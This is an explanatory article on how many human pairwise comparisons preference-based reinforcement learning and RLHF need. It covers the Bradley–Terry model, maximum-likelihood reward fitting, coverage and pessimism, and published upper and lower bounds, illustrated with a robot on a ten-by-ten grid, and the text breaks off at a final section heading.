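# How much human feedback is needed to learn preferences in large state and action spaces

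## What is being learned from comparisons, and how is the feedback counted?

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward is normally a number that a programmer's formula assigns to the agent's behaviour, such as points in a game or metres covered by a simulated robot. For many tasks nobody knows how to write that formula, so preference-based reinforcement learning uses human judgement instead. A person picks the better of two pieces of behaviour, and the agent infers from many such choices what it should do. When the agent is a language model, this approach is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

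Human comparisons are slow and expensive to collect, so the method is practical only if it needs few of them. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) pointed out that people cannot score all of the hundreds or thousands of hours of experience an agent may need. They had people judge a small sample instead, and trained a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips with 900 comparisons, collected in less than an hour. Theorists study the more general question of how fast the number of comparisons must grow as the number of situations and possible actions grows.

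### A robot in a grid of 100 cells

In a simple example, a robot moves around a floor of ten by ten cells. At each step it tries to move north, east, south or west. Its current cell is the *state* and the move is the *action*. An episode starts in a random cell and lasts a fixed number of steps, the *horizon* H, which is 20 here. The record of one episode, twenty cells and twenty moves in order, is a *trajectory*. A *policy* is a rule that gives a move, or the probability of each move, for every cell. Even counting only policies that always pick the same move in the same cell, there are 4^100, or about 10^60.

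The *reward* is a table of how much the robot's owner likes each move in each cell. It has 400 entries, each a number between 0 and 1. A trajectory's reward is the sum of the twenty entries it passes through, and the value of a policy is the average of that sum over many episodes. The owner could not write the table down, but she can compare two trajectories and say which she prefers.

The goal is a good policy, though the theory only requires a nearly optimal one. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, use the standard definition, in which a policy is *ε-optimal* if its expected reward is within ε of the best achievable. If the best policy earns 12 per episode on average, a 0.5-optimal one earns at least 11.5.

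### The Bradley–Terry model

Some assumption has to connect the owner's hidden rewards with her visible choices. Most of the literature takes the one that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons. With r(A) for the reward of trajectory A, the probability that she prefers A to B is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

If the two rewards are equal, the exponential is 1 and the probability that she picks A is 1/2. If A's reward is higher by 2, the probability is 1/(1 + 0.135), or about 0.88, so she still picks the worse trajectory about 12% of the time. Christiano and colleagues note that chess ratings work the same way, with the gap between two players' ratings giving the odds of a win.

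The *link function* turns a reward difference into a probability. In the Bradley–Terry model it is the logistic curve above, but other functions also work. Wang and colleagues require only that the learner knows the link, that it equals 1/2 at zero, and that its slope is everywhere at least some positive minimum. How flat the logistic curve becomes at large differences strongly affects how much feedback is needed. They prove that the best policy can be impossible to identify if the link is unknown, or if the judge always picks the higher reward.

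A judge who never errs can be a problem because her answers show which run is better but not by how much. Suppose the robot sometimes slips. Route A earns 1 every time, while route B earns 0 on half of its runs and a fixed amount on the other half, which the learner knows only to be either 1.5 or 3. An unerring owner gives the same answers in both cases, ranking a good run of B above A and a bad run below it. Yet B averages 0.75 in the first case, which makes A the better route, and 1.5 in the second, which makes B better. If the owner sometimes made mistakes, the learner could infer the size of the differences from how often she made them.

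Real people may not choose in this way. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) show that a set of choice frequencies fits the Bradley–Terry model only if the odds of A against B always equal a ratio of two positive numbers, one belonging to A and one to B. That rules out cycles in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) finds traces of such cycles in votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors compare the answers of two language models. Pukdee and colleagues prove that when the frequencies do not fit, the standard fitting procedure still aims at the Bradley–Terry model closest to them. More data of the same kind does not remove the remaining mismatch.

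People also deviate from the model in more ordinary ways. Christiano and colleagues assumed that a person answers at random 10% of the time, however obvious the question, which caps the probability of a correct answer at 95%. A near-even split may mean that the options have equal reward or that the judges did not look closely enough, and *Attention Limited Reward Learning* shows that the labels alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right. Most bounds in this field ignore these problems and assume that the model, including its link, is correct.

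### From answers to a policy

The usual pipeline has three steps.

1. Collect comparisons. The robot runs some episodes, and the owner sees trajectories in pairs and picks one from each.
2. Fit a reward model, a function that assigns a score to any behaviour, to her answers.
3. Optimise a policy with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, using the fitted scores as the reward.

The fitting step is nearly always *maximum likelihood*: choose the reward under which the answers actually received were most probable. If τ⁺ is the trajectory she preferred in a pair, τ⁻ the other one, and σ the logistic function, the fitted reward after n comparisons is

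$$\hat r = \arg\max_r \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sigma\big(r(\tau_i^+) - r(\tau_i^-)\big)$$

With a single pair, the best fit is easy to find by hand. If the owner compares the same two trajectories ten times and picks A seven times, the likelihood peaks where the model gives A a probability of 0.7, which is a reward difference of ln(7/3), or about 0.85. With many pairs that share cells, the fit is a compromise between all of them. In the grid, each trajectory reduces to 400 counts of how often each cell-and-move pair occurred. The owner's choice then depends on the difference between two lists of counts, weighted by the unknown entries of the table. This is logistic regression, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* for rewards that are linear in known features. The problem is convex, so standard solvers handle it efficiently, according to Schlaginhaufen,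 Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025) in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*. The bottleneck at this step is getting the owner's answers rather than computation.

The steps don't have to run once each, in order. Christiano and colleagues ran all three at the same time, so people kept judging new behaviour as the agent improved, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes the generic algorithm as a loop between reward learning and policy training. In *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023) instead gather every trajectory before anyone answers a question. People can then judge the whole batch in parallel, without waiting for the agent to produce more behaviour.

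For language models, the prompt is treated as the state and the whole response as the action, so an episode has one step. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes first training a model that can follow a user's questions, then collecting comparisons, fitting a reward model to them, and optimising the policy against that reward model. The optimisation usually includes a penalty on the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from the model it started from, because a policy that drifts too far tends to exploit errors in the reward model.

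### What one answer conveys

A question with two possible answers yields at most one bit of information. *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (2020) gives this as the reason learning from comparisons can require so much data. *APReL* (2021), which presents a software library for robot learning, illustrates the limit with two clips of a car at an intersection, one speeding up and one slowing down. The yield is usually lower than one bit. Suppose the learner knows that two trajectories differ by 2 in reward but has no idea which is better. The owner's answer, which is right 88% of the time, then yields about 0.47 bits. By contrast, an agent with a programmed reward would receive twenty numbers from every episode in the grid. Lambert reports in *Preference Data* that annotators for language models often mark how strongly they prefer a response on a five-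 or eight-point scale, but that developers in early work with such a scale, and in other work since, still reduced the mark to a binary signal before training the reward model.

Comparisons also reveal only differences in reward, not its absolute level. Adding 0.1 to all 400 entries of the owner's table raises the total reward of both trajectories in any pair by 2, so their difference and every probability in the formula stay the same. For a language model, the unknown constant can differ from prompt to prompt, since people compare responses to the same prompt. Researchers fix the level by convention. Christiano and colleagues rescale the fitted rewards to an average of zero. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) requires the unknown weights to sum to zero. Wang and colleagues measure every trajectory against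 one fixed trajectory.

This does not affect the search for the best policy, because a constant shift changes the value of every policy by the same amount. But we cannot tell from the fitted reward whether the best available behaviour is any good. Lambert notes that the preferred answer in a pair may be just as incorrect as the rejected one. The ambiguity can also go beyond a constant. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) notes that the reward that explains a set of feedback is generally not unique. In the grid, for instance, the entries for a corner remain completely unknown if no judged trajectory visits it.

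### Questions to people and episodes in the environment

Papers use "sample complexity" for two different counts, so a reader can come away with the wrong number. The *interaction complexity* is the number of episodes the robot must run, whether or not anyone watches, to find out where its moves lead and to practise. The *query complexity* is the number of comparisons that people must make. Wang and colleagues use "sample complexity" only for interactions and say so in a footnote. Zhan and colleagues use it for both counts and distinguish them with subscripts. Christiano and colleagues use "interaction complexity" for the demands on the human, which is the opposite of the usage here.

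In practice the two counts can differ by a factor of thousands. In one experiment by Christiano and colleagues, an agent learned to keep level with other cars in the video game Enduro from about 1,300 comparisons and 4 million frames of play, or roughly 3,000 frames per comparison. Frames are steps rather than episodes, a difference that can also mislead readers comparing papers. *Exploration-Driven Policy Optimization in RLHF* (2024) offers a simple explanation for the gap: human feedback is used only to estimate the reward, whereas the agent may need many rounds of improvement and many samples to evaluate each policy.

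Query complexity is the total number of questions put to the judge. The algorithm of Wang and colleagues asks the judge to compare the same pair of trajectories many times and averages the answers to reduce the noise, and each repetition counts as a separate query.

### How to read a bound

A typical theorem guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, an algorithm finds an ε-optimal policy using at most N comparisons. If δ is 0.05 and the entire training were repeated many times, with the robot's slips and the owner's answers varying randomly, no more than one run in twenty would end with a policy that isn't ε-optimal. The guarantee covers every reward and environment that satisfies the theorem's assumptions, including the hardest, so an ordinary problem may need far fewer comparisons.

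Papers usually give N, the number of comparisons, as a growth rate. In the main theorem of Zhan and colleagues, N grows in proportion to log(1/δ)/ε², times factors for the reward and the horizon, where ε is the permitted error and δ is the risk of failure. Halving ε therefore quadruples N, while cutting δ from 5% to 0.5% less than doubles it. Such rates leave out constant factors and often logarithms, so they are useful for seeing what N depends on but a poor guide to how many comparisons to collect.

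This kind of result is an *upper bound*, meaning that N comparisons are enough but a better algorithm might need fewer. A *lower bound* states that, for any algorithm, there is some problem in the class on which fewer than N comparisons leave too large an error. The simplest lower bounds come from counting bits. Suppose the owner has one of the 4^100 fixed rules in mind, and the reward is 1 for each move that agrees with it and 0 otherwise. A sequence of n two-way answers has at most 2^n possible outcomes, and 4^100 = 2^200, so an algorithm that must always return her exact rule needs at least 200 answers, however well it chooses the questions and even if she never errs.

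Upper and lower bounds that grow at the same rate settle how much feedback is needed, up to constants. Zhu and colleagues prove such bounds for rewards with a fixed number of unknown weights, provided that the data represent the behaviours that matter. Their paper also gives a lower bound that applies to only one method. On some problems, a policy that simply maximises the fitted reward has an expected shortfall of at least 0.1 however many comparisons it learns from, although a more cautious use of the same data succeeds.

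Some papers bound *regret* instead, which is the reward lost while learning. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues define it for an agent that runs two policies in every round: take the shortfall of each from the best achievable value, average the two, and add up the averages over all T rounds. If V* is the best achievable value and V_t and V_t′ are the values of the two policies in round t, then

$$R(T) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \big(2V^{*} - V_t - V_t'\big)$$

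If regret after T rounds is 5√T, it totals 500 after 10,000 rounds, or 0.05 per round, and the average keeps shrinking. Regret is the right measure if bad behaviour during training does real damage. A regret bound does not guarantee that the last policy is good, since that policy may be one of the agent's experiments, so Schlaginhaufen and colleagues prove a separate guarantee for the policy their algorithm returns. A regret bound also does not necessarily give the number of questions asked, because in their set-up the agent may run a round without asking anyone.

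### How large is large?

The grid is small because its reward fits in a table. Zhan and colleagues treat a table as a special case of a linear reward, with one unknown weight per entry, so the feature dimension d of the grid is 100 × 4 = 400. If the robot also had a battery with ten levels of charge that affected what it ought to do, the table would have 4,000 entries. The simulated robots of Christiano and colleagues have dozens of degrees of freedom that vary continuously, so a finite table could cover them only by rounding.

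A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) has about 10^470 possible 100-token responses to each prompt, far too many to list or ask people about individually. If query complexity had to grow with the number of states and actions, learning from human comparisons would be infeasible for language models.

The solution is to assume that the reward depends on fewer unknowns than there are behaviours. A language model turns each prompt and response into a list of numbers, called features, and a reward model can be a weighted sum of these. Liu and colleagues report that the list has 768 numbers for the smallest GPT-2 and 12,288 for GPT-3. With GPT-3's features, there are about thirty times as many unknowns as in the grid, but the number does not grow with the length of the response. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that treating only the weights as unknown is a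 simplification, because the developers of InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained on human rankings, could also adjust the features during reward training.

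## How many comparisons does a reward with a fixed number of parameters need?

If the reward is a weighted sum of d known features, the number of comparisons needed grows in proportion to d/ε², times a factor for how well the comparisons cover the best behaviour. The number of states and actions matters only if it changes d or the coverage. The main result of this kind comes from Zhu and colleagues, who study a fixed set of comparisons that someone has already collected. They write the reward for taking action a in state s as

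$$r(s,a) = \theta \cdot \phi(s,a) = \theta_1\phi_1(s,a) + \dots + \theta_d\phi_d(s,a)$$

where the learner knows the features φ but not the weights θ. For a table, each feature is 1 for its own state and action and 0 for every other, so the weights are simply the entries.

The basic version of the theorem covers one-step episodes, such as a prompt and its response. It assumes that the Bradley–Terry model holds, that the features and weights are bounded, and that the prompts in the data come from the same distribution as those the policy will receive.

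### Why the error shrinks as √(d/n)

For comparison number i, let x_i be the features of one option minus the features of the other. The judge prefers the first with probability σ(θ*·x_i), where θ* stands for the true weights. Let θ̂ be the weights fitted by maximum likelihood and Δ = θ̂ − θ* their error. Zhu and colleagues measure this error by

$$\|\Delta\|_D = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (\Delta\cdot x_i)^2}$$

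Each term Δ·x_i is the mistake that the fitted model makes about the reward difference in one pair, so the formula gives the typical size of that mistake over the pairs in the data. It is the norm set by the data covariance, the matrix

$$\Sigma_D = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i x_i^{\top}$$

which records how much the compared options differed in each feature.

The fitted weights minimise the average negative log-likelihood of the answers. The proof compares the curvature of this loss with the noise in the answers. The curvature depends on the slope of the logistic curve, which is steep when the two options have similar rewards and nearly flat when one is much better. Let γ be the smallest slope that the limits on features and weights allow. If the weights move from θ* by Δ, the loss rises by at least about γ‖Δ‖² more than its gradient at θ* predicts.

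With unlimited data that gradient would be zero. With n answers it is an average of n random terms, each equal to x_i times the gap between the actual answer (0 or 1) and its probability. The gaps are independent and average out to zero. If we measure each direction in feature space on the scale on which the data vary, the d directions together contribute a squared error of about d/n, or (d + log(1/δ))/n if we want a guarantee that fails with probability at most δ. The fitted weights have, by definition, no higher a loss than the true ones, so the noise must be large enough to offset the curvature:

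$$\gamma\,\|\Delta\|_D^2 \;\le\; C\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{n}}\;\|\Delta\|_D$$

Dividing both sides by γ‖Δ‖ gives the result:

$$\|\Delta\|_D \;\le\; \frac{C}{\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

The constant C does not depend on the problem. The full theorem adds a small regularising term for data that leave some direction untested. The argument does not use the number of states or actions. Doubling the number of features roughly doubles the number of comparisons needed for the same error.

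The same square root appears when estimating a coin's bias from repeated tosses. If two options differ in reward by 0.1, the judge picks the better one 52.5% of the time, and it takes about 1,600 answers before that excess over 50% is twice its standard error. A difference of 0.05 takes about 6,400. The constant γ can increase the number of comparisons needed far more, since Zhan and colleagues note that 1/γ can grow exponentially with the range of the rewards.

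### Directions that the comparisons rarely test

A small value of ‖Δ‖ does not mean that every weight is accurate. Suppose the robot's owner judges a route by two features, the distance covered and the time spent on the carpet, and has answered 1,000 questions. In 990 of them the routes differed by one unit of distance and not at all in carpet time. In the other 10 they differed by one unit of carpet time and not in distance. The squared norm of the error is then

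$$\|\Delta\|_D^2 = 0.99\,\Delta_{\text{distance}}^2 + 0.01\,\Delta_{\text{carpet}}^2$$

If the theorem guarantees a norm of at most 0.1, the weight on distance is off by at most about 0.1, but the weight on carpet time may be off by as much as 1. If the owner had never compared routes with different carpet times, the second coefficient would be zero, and the norm could be zero even if the carpet weight were completely wrong. A learner that chooses its own comparisons could include more routes with different carpet times, as Zhu and colleagues suggest for data collected during training.

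In a table, the same issue can be drawn as a graph in which each entry is a point and a line joins any two entries the owner has compared. If the graph is connected, the comparisons determine all the entries up to a common constant. If she compared moves within the kitchen and within the hall, but never a move in one with a move in the other, the graph splits into two parts, and more comparisons of this kind won't reveal which room she prefers. This doesn't matter when each episode is a single step from a given cell, because the robot never has to choose between the rooms. In a longer episode, it may have to choose which room to enter.

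### Why the greedy policy can fail

The usual next step is to act greedily, choosing whatever has the highest fitted reward. In the carpet example, suppose the true weights are 1 for distance and 0 for carpet time. Route A covers one unit of distance and avoids the carpet, so its true reward is 1. Route B covers no distance and spends two units of time on the carpet, so its true reward is 0. Fitted weights of 0.95 and 0.8 are within the guarantee, since their error has a norm of about 0.094. With these weights, A scores 0.95 and B scores 1.6, so the greedy policy picks B.

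This happens because maximising over many options tends to select those whose reward the model has overestimated, and the overestimates can be largest where there is the least data. Further data will eventually correct the mistake if 1% of all questions continue to be about the carpet, but if no more carpet questions follow the first ten, the mistake can persist however many questions about distance are asked.

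Zhu and colleagues replace the fitted reward by a pessimistic estimate. They take the set of all weights that lie within the error bound around θ̂, score each policy by the least favourable weights in the set, and choose the policy with the highest score. For linear rewards the score has a closed form. If φ(π) is the average feature vector that policy π produces and f is the error bound, the score is

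$$\hat J(\pi) = \hat\theta\cdot\big(\phi(\pi)-v\big) \;-\; f\,\sqrt{\big(\phi(\pi)-v\big)^{\top}\Sigma_D^{-1}\big(\phi(\pi)-v\big)}$$

The second term penalises behaviour that the comparisons hardly cover. With f = 0.1 and the reference vector v set to zero, route A scores 0.95 − 0.10 = 0.85 and route B scores 1.6 − 2 = −0.4, so the pessimistic policy takes route A.

The reference vector is included because comparisons only provide information about differences between responses. In an example from the paper, one response has features (1, 1) and the other has (1, 0). Comparing them shows how much the second feature is worth but nothing about the first, which both responses share. Without a reference vector, the penalty on the response (1, 1) could be arbitrarily large, even though the data are enough to determine which response is better. Subtracting the reference vector (1, 0) from both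 removes the shared part. As a rule of thumb, the paper recommends using the most common feature vector in the data as the reference.

### Coverage of the best policy is enough

Pessimism has the advantage that the data need to cover only the best policy. To see why, assume that the true weights lie in the set, as they do with probability at least 1 − δ. The chosen policy is then worth at least its pessimistic score. That score is at least as high as the best policy's, because the algorithm picks the maximum. So the loss from choosing the wrong policy is no greater than the amount by which pessimism undervalues the best one. That amount is at most twice the error bound f times

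$$\Lambda = \sqrt{\big(\phi(\pi^*)-v\big)^{\top}\Sigma_D^{-1}\big(\phi(\pi^*)-v\big)}$$

where π* is the best policy. Λ measures *coverage*: it is the largest possible ratio between the error about the best policy and the typical error over the compared pairs. A low value means good coverage. Solving for the number of comparisons that keeps the shortfall below ε gives

$$n \;\propto\; \frac{\Lambda^2\,\big(d+\log(1/\delta)\big)}{\gamma^2\,\varepsilon^2}$$

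In the carpet example, Λ is about 1 if route A is best and 20 if route B is best. With the same mix of questions, the owner would have to answer about 400 times as many to guarantee the same accuracy if route B is best. *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves a bound for more general rewards. When the reward is linear, this bound depends on Λ, d and ε in the same way, again with a factor that grows exponentially with the range of the rewards.

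If the data cover the best policy poorly, the guarantee still holds relative to any policy they cover well. The owner may not get the best route, but she will get one nearly as good as the best route her answers cover well.

Zhu and colleagues also ran a simulation with artificial labels on a four-action problem designed to make the greedy policy fail. They varied n from 10 to 500 and ran 100 trials at each size. The fitted weights converged in the norm ‖Δ‖, but the greedy policy did not become good. The pessimistic policy's shortfall shrank towards zero, consistent with their theorem that it falls at least as fast as 1/√n on this problem.

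For a neural network, the pessimistic score may be impossible to compute directly. The paper suggests several approximations, including the usual penalty for differing from the starting model. This penalty discourages responses unlike those in the data, but the theorem does not cover it because it does not measure the uncertainty in each response's reward.

### What no method can improve

The lower bound of Zhu and colleagues applies to every method that learns from fixed data. For more than six features, a coverage factor Λ of at least 2 and a large enough n, they show that some choice of features exists for which any method has, on some problem, a shortfall of at least

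$$C\,\Lambda\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

The number of comparisons must therefore grow at least as fast as dΛ²/ε². The upper and lower bounds depend in the same way on the number of features, the coverage and the accuracy, which settles how these three affect the number of comparisons needed in the worst case. Only the upper bound depends on γ. The paper calls its method optimal up to constants because it holds the sizes of the features and weights fixed, which also fixes γ.

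The lower bound also applies to the worst-case features, and particular features can require fewer comparisons. *Pure Exploration with Structured Preference Feedback* (2021), which studies people who choose from a set of options with linear scores, has a similar limitation because its lower bound matches its upper bound on a worst-case instance. With a single state, K actions and no shared features, the difference can be large. If the owner compares every pair of actions equally often, Λ² is about K/2, and since d = K, the formula for fixed data grows as K²/ε². Algorithms that choose their questions can find a nearly best action with a number of comparisons that grows only as K/ε², under an assumption about consistent preferences described below.

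The upper bound extends to comparisons of whole trajectories and to rankings of K responses. A trajectory's features are the sums of the features at its steps, and the same rate holds if the learner knows how the environment responds to each action. But long trajectories allow large reward differences, which reduce γ. For rankings, the developers of InstructGPT split each one into all its pairs and fitted the Bradley–Terry model to them. Zhu and colleagues show that the error still falls as √(d/n), where n is the number of rankings. A ranking of nine responses contains 36 pairs, but these don't count as 36 separate comparisons in the theorem. Once n is large, fitting the likelihood of the whole ranking is more accurate than splitting it into pairs, and in simulations with three features the advantage was bigger for rankings of nine than of four.

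### Tables in an environment the agent has to explore

An agent that acts while it learns can choose which trajectories to generate for comparison, whereas a learner with fixed data is limited to the coverage of that data. *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) gives what it describes as the first guarantee for a finite number of comparisons in this setting. It considers a tabular problem with S states, A actions and H steps, and scales the rewards so that the best policy's expected total is at most 1. An ε of 0.05 therefore means a shortfall of 5% of that maximum.

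They assume that if one policy has a higher value than another from some state, a random trajectory of the better policy beats a random trajectory of the other more than half the time, by a margin at least proportional to the difference in value. This doesn't require a Bradley–Terry model. Their best bound also needs *strong stochastic transitivity*, which means that if policy 1 is better than policy 2, and policy 2 is better than policy 3, then 1 beats 3 at least as often as 1 beats 2 and at least as often as 2 beats 3.

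Both conditions apply to policies rather than single trajectories, which makes them stronger than they look. For example, if one policy always earns 1 and another earns 6 on a fifth of its runs and 0 on the rest, the second is better on average, at 1.2. But if the owner judges single trajectories according to the Bradley–Terry model, the second wins only about 41% of the time, and the assumption fails. Xu and colleagues show that the conditions hold if the probability of winning rises linearly with the reward difference, or if the environment is deterministic and the better trajectory always wins by the same margin.

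Their algorithm works backwards from the last step. In each state it tries the A possible actions, follows each one with the best continuation found so far, and asks the owner to compare the resulting partial trajectories. A *dueling bandit* algorithm, which finds the best of several options from noisy comparisons, decides which actions to compare. To find one of A actions within ε′ of the best, it needs about A/ε′² comparisons. Mistakes can add up over H steps, so the algorithm allows an error of only about ε/H in each state. The total follows directly:

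$$S \times \frac{A}{(\varepsilon/H)^2} = \frac{H^2SA}{\varepsilon^2}$$

up to a constant and a logarithm. The agent can reach this number of comparisons even without a simulator that places it in any state it likes. It then practises reaching each state by giving itself an artificial reward for arriving there, which costs steps in the environment but no answers from the owner. The number of steps grows as H³S²A/ε³, plus a term in S⁴AH³/ε. A second version of the algorithm reduces the ε³ to ε² and saves a factor of H in the leading term, but its number of comparisons grows as HS²A/ε², which is worse by a factor of S/H. A developer for whom answers are more expensive than robot time would choose the first version.

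Xu and colleagues take a lower bound from ordinary reinforcement learning, which implies that the number of comparisons must grow at least as fast as SA/ε². With a table, answers about one state do not help in another, so the number must depend on S and A. In 2020 this left a gap of H² between the upper and lower bounds. The lower bound may well be too low, because it comes from a problem where the learner sees numerical rewards rather than only choices, so the gap does not show which bound was loose.

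The experiments used simulated answers on two kinds of small problems, a four-by-four grid and random environments with 20 states and 5 steps. The algorithm did better overall than two earlier methods, with a budget of two to eight episodes per non-terminal state and 32 repetitions of each experiment. In the grid, the algorithm nearly always found the exact best policy when the simulated judge made almost no mistakes, but the results of all three methods varied widely when the judge was noisier.

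### Linear rewards for whole trajectories

*Dueling RL* (Pacchiano, Saha and Lee, 2021) replaces the table with d features of a whole trajectory. These features need not be sums over steps. For example, one could be whether the robot ever returned to its charger, which no table of cells and moves can express. The paper assumes the Bradley–Terry model, known features and bounded weights, and measures regret rather than the number of comparisons needed to find an ε-optimal policy.

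If the agent knows how the environment behaves, the algorithm keeps a list of all policies that could still be the best given the answers so far. In each round it runs the two listed policies whose expected features differ most in the directions where its reward estimate is least certain, and asks the owner to compare the two trajectories. The regret after T rounds grows as d√T, apart from logarithms, the curvature constant and the assumed limits on features and weights, and does not depend on the number of states or actions. Known lower bounds for linear rewards also grow as d√T, so the dependence on d and T is nearly the best possible in the worst case.

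Each round uses one comparison. After T rounds, the average regret per round is about d/√T, so about d²/ε² comparisons are enough to bring it down to ε. This average is also the expected shortfall of a policy picked at random from those the agent ran. The bound for fixed data has a factor of d instead of d², but it also includes the coverage factor Λ², which can itself grow with d, as it does when a single state has many actions.

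If the agent does not know how the environment behaves, two further terms enter the regret:

$$d\sqrt{T} \;+\; H^{3/2}\sqrt{SA\,d\,TH} \;+\; HS\sqrt{A\,d\,TH}$$

The numbers of states and actions matter again because the learner must also learn where each move leads. The difficulty of learning the owner's preferences depends only on the features.

### Doubling the floor

If the robot's floor grows from 100 to 200 cells and nothing else changes, a table has 800 unknown entries instead of 400. If the owner compares two random moves in a random cell, the coverage factor for the best one-step policy is Λ² = 9/8 on a floor of any size, because each cell still has four moves. The bound for fixed data therefore doubles.

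The reward could instead depend on ten fixed features, such as the distance to the nearest wall or whether the cell has a carpet. The reward for the larger floor has the same ten weights, and if the new half resembles the old one, the coverage does not change either, so the bound stays the same. If the new half contains a staircase and nobody has compared routes near it, coverage gets worse and the owner has to answer more questions.

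The table below gives the factor by which each bound grows when horizon, accuracy and coverage are held fixed. The two rates for Pacchiano and colleagues come from dividing their regret bound by T and solving for the T that brings the average below ε.

| Guarantee | Rate of growth | Twice the cells, table | Twice the cells, ten features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues, fixed data | dΛ²/ε² | 2 | 1 |
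| Xu and colleagues, fewer comparisons | H²SA/ε² | 2 | 2 |
| Xu and colleagues, fewer steps | HS²A/ε² | 4 | 4 |
| Lower bound for tables | SA/ε² | 2 | does not apply |
| Pacchiano and colleagues, known environment | d²/ε² | 4 | 1 |
| Pacchiano and colleagues, unknown environment | largest term in S: H³S²Ad/ε² | up to 8 | up to 4 |

Only the ratios within a row are meaningful, because each bound hides a different constant and the rows rest on different assumptions. The bounds of Xu and colleagues grow even with ten features because their algorithm doesn't use features. They also require each state to belong to a single step, so 100 cells over 20 steps count as 2,000 states, although the owner's table has only 400 entries. If the robot also needs 40% more steps to cross the larger floor, S and the lower bound both rise by a factor of 2.8. The upper bound of H²SA/ε² rises by a factor of about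 5.5, so the H² gap between the bounds widens as the floor grows.

In the last row, the bound on the number of questions may quadruple on the larger floor, even though the owner's preferences still depend on only ten features and are no harder to learn. This is because the algorithm asks her to compare two trajectories in every round, including rounds it needs mainly to learn where the robot's moves lead.

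## Must people answer more questions when the environment is harder to explore?

In principle, they don't have to. Suppose half the doors on the robot's floor stick, so that it needs thousands of extra episodes to learn how to get through them. Its owner still wants the same things from it, and the robot can't learn anything about doors from her answers, so it could practise on the doors for as long as necessary without bothering her. Unlike the algorithm of Pacchiano and colleagues, later ones separate learning about the environment from learning about preferences, and for some of them the bound on the number of questions doesn't depend on the environment.

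### Asking only when the plausible rewards disagree

Wang and colleagues place a component called the Preference-to-Reward interface between the owner and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. The algorithm needs a numerical reward for whatever the robot does. The interface supplies that number, and the owner has to answer a question only if the interface can't work out the number from her earlier answers.

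The interface starts with a set of candidate rewards, which contains every reward the designer considers possible. The robot runs one episode with random moves, and this trajectory, τ₀, serves as the fixed standard of comparison. When the learning algorithm requests the reward of a trajectory τ, the interface does the following.

1. If it has already supplied a number for τ, it returns the same number.
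2. Otherwise it calculates how much better τ is than τ₀ under each remaining candidate. If the largest and smallest results differ by less than a set tolerance, it returns any one of them.
3. If they differ by more, the owner compares τ with τ₀ many times. The interface takes the fraction of times she chose τ and inverts the link function to turn it into a reward difference.
4. It records this difference and discards all candidates that fit the recorded differences poorly.

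For example, if the owner picks τ in 620 of 1,000 comparisons, the interface records a difference of about 0.49 and discards a candidate under which τ is better by 2. The owner judges only trajectories that the robot has produced, because people may find artificial ones hard to compare.

Wang and colleagues describe problems with two simpler ways to turn preferences into rewards. The first is to ask about every episode, which makes the number of questions grow with the number of episodes and forces training to stop and wait for answers. The second is to learn the whole reward before training starts, as the developers of InstructGPT did. Without good existing data, the robot would first have to find the behaviours worth asking about, which is at least as hard as the reinforcement learning problem itself. With the interface, the learning algorithm does this exploration during training anyway.

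### How much error the learning algorithm must tolerate

The rewards from the interface contain small errors, so the guarantee requires a learning algorithm that tolerates them. Wang and colleagues call an algorithm *g(ε)-robust* if it still finds an ε-optimal policy when every reward it receives is off by up to g(ε). Their theorem also assumes that the true reward is among the candidates. The minimum slope of the link function, α, has the same role here as γ in the bounds for fixed data.

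Suppose a robust algorithm needs C episodes when it has a programmed reward. With the interface it needs the same C episodes and, apart from constants and logarithms, at most

$$\frac{d^2}{\alpha^2\, g(\varepsilon)^2}$$

comparisons. For a linear reward, d is the number of weights, and for other rewards the eluder dimension takes its place.

One factor of d is the number of trajectories that lead to questions. Each reveals something the earlier answers left open, and after about d of them the remaining candidate rewards agree on everything to within the tolerance. The other factor comes from repeating each question. The combined error in all d recorded differences must be small so that the interface doesn't discard the true reward. Each difference must therefore be √d times more accurate, which takes d times as many repetitions.

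In a tabular environment, a learning algorithm can tolerate small errors in the rewards with only a constant-factor increase in the number of episodes. If the reward at each step is off by at most ε/(4H), the value of any policy over H steps is off by at most ε/4. A policy that is within ε/2 of the best under the slightly wrong rewards is then within ε of the best under the true ones, so the algorithm only has to aim for ε/2 instead of ε. If the number of episodes grows as 1/ε², this requires four times as many episodes, however large the environment is.

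For other algorithms, the difficulty of the environment can affect the number of questions through g. One example is GOLF, an algorithm for environments too large for a table. The error it tolerates shrinks with the square root of the *Bellman–eluder dimension*, a measure of how hard the long-run value of actions is to learn, so the number of comparisons grows in proportion to that dimension. The paper also gives a general method for making any algorithm robust, but only against errors of about 1/C. Substituting this into the theorem gives d²C²/α² comparisons, which grows with the square of the number of episodes. A harder environment therefore leaves the owner's workload unchanged only if the learning algorithm tolerates errors of the same size there.

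### The calculation for the grid

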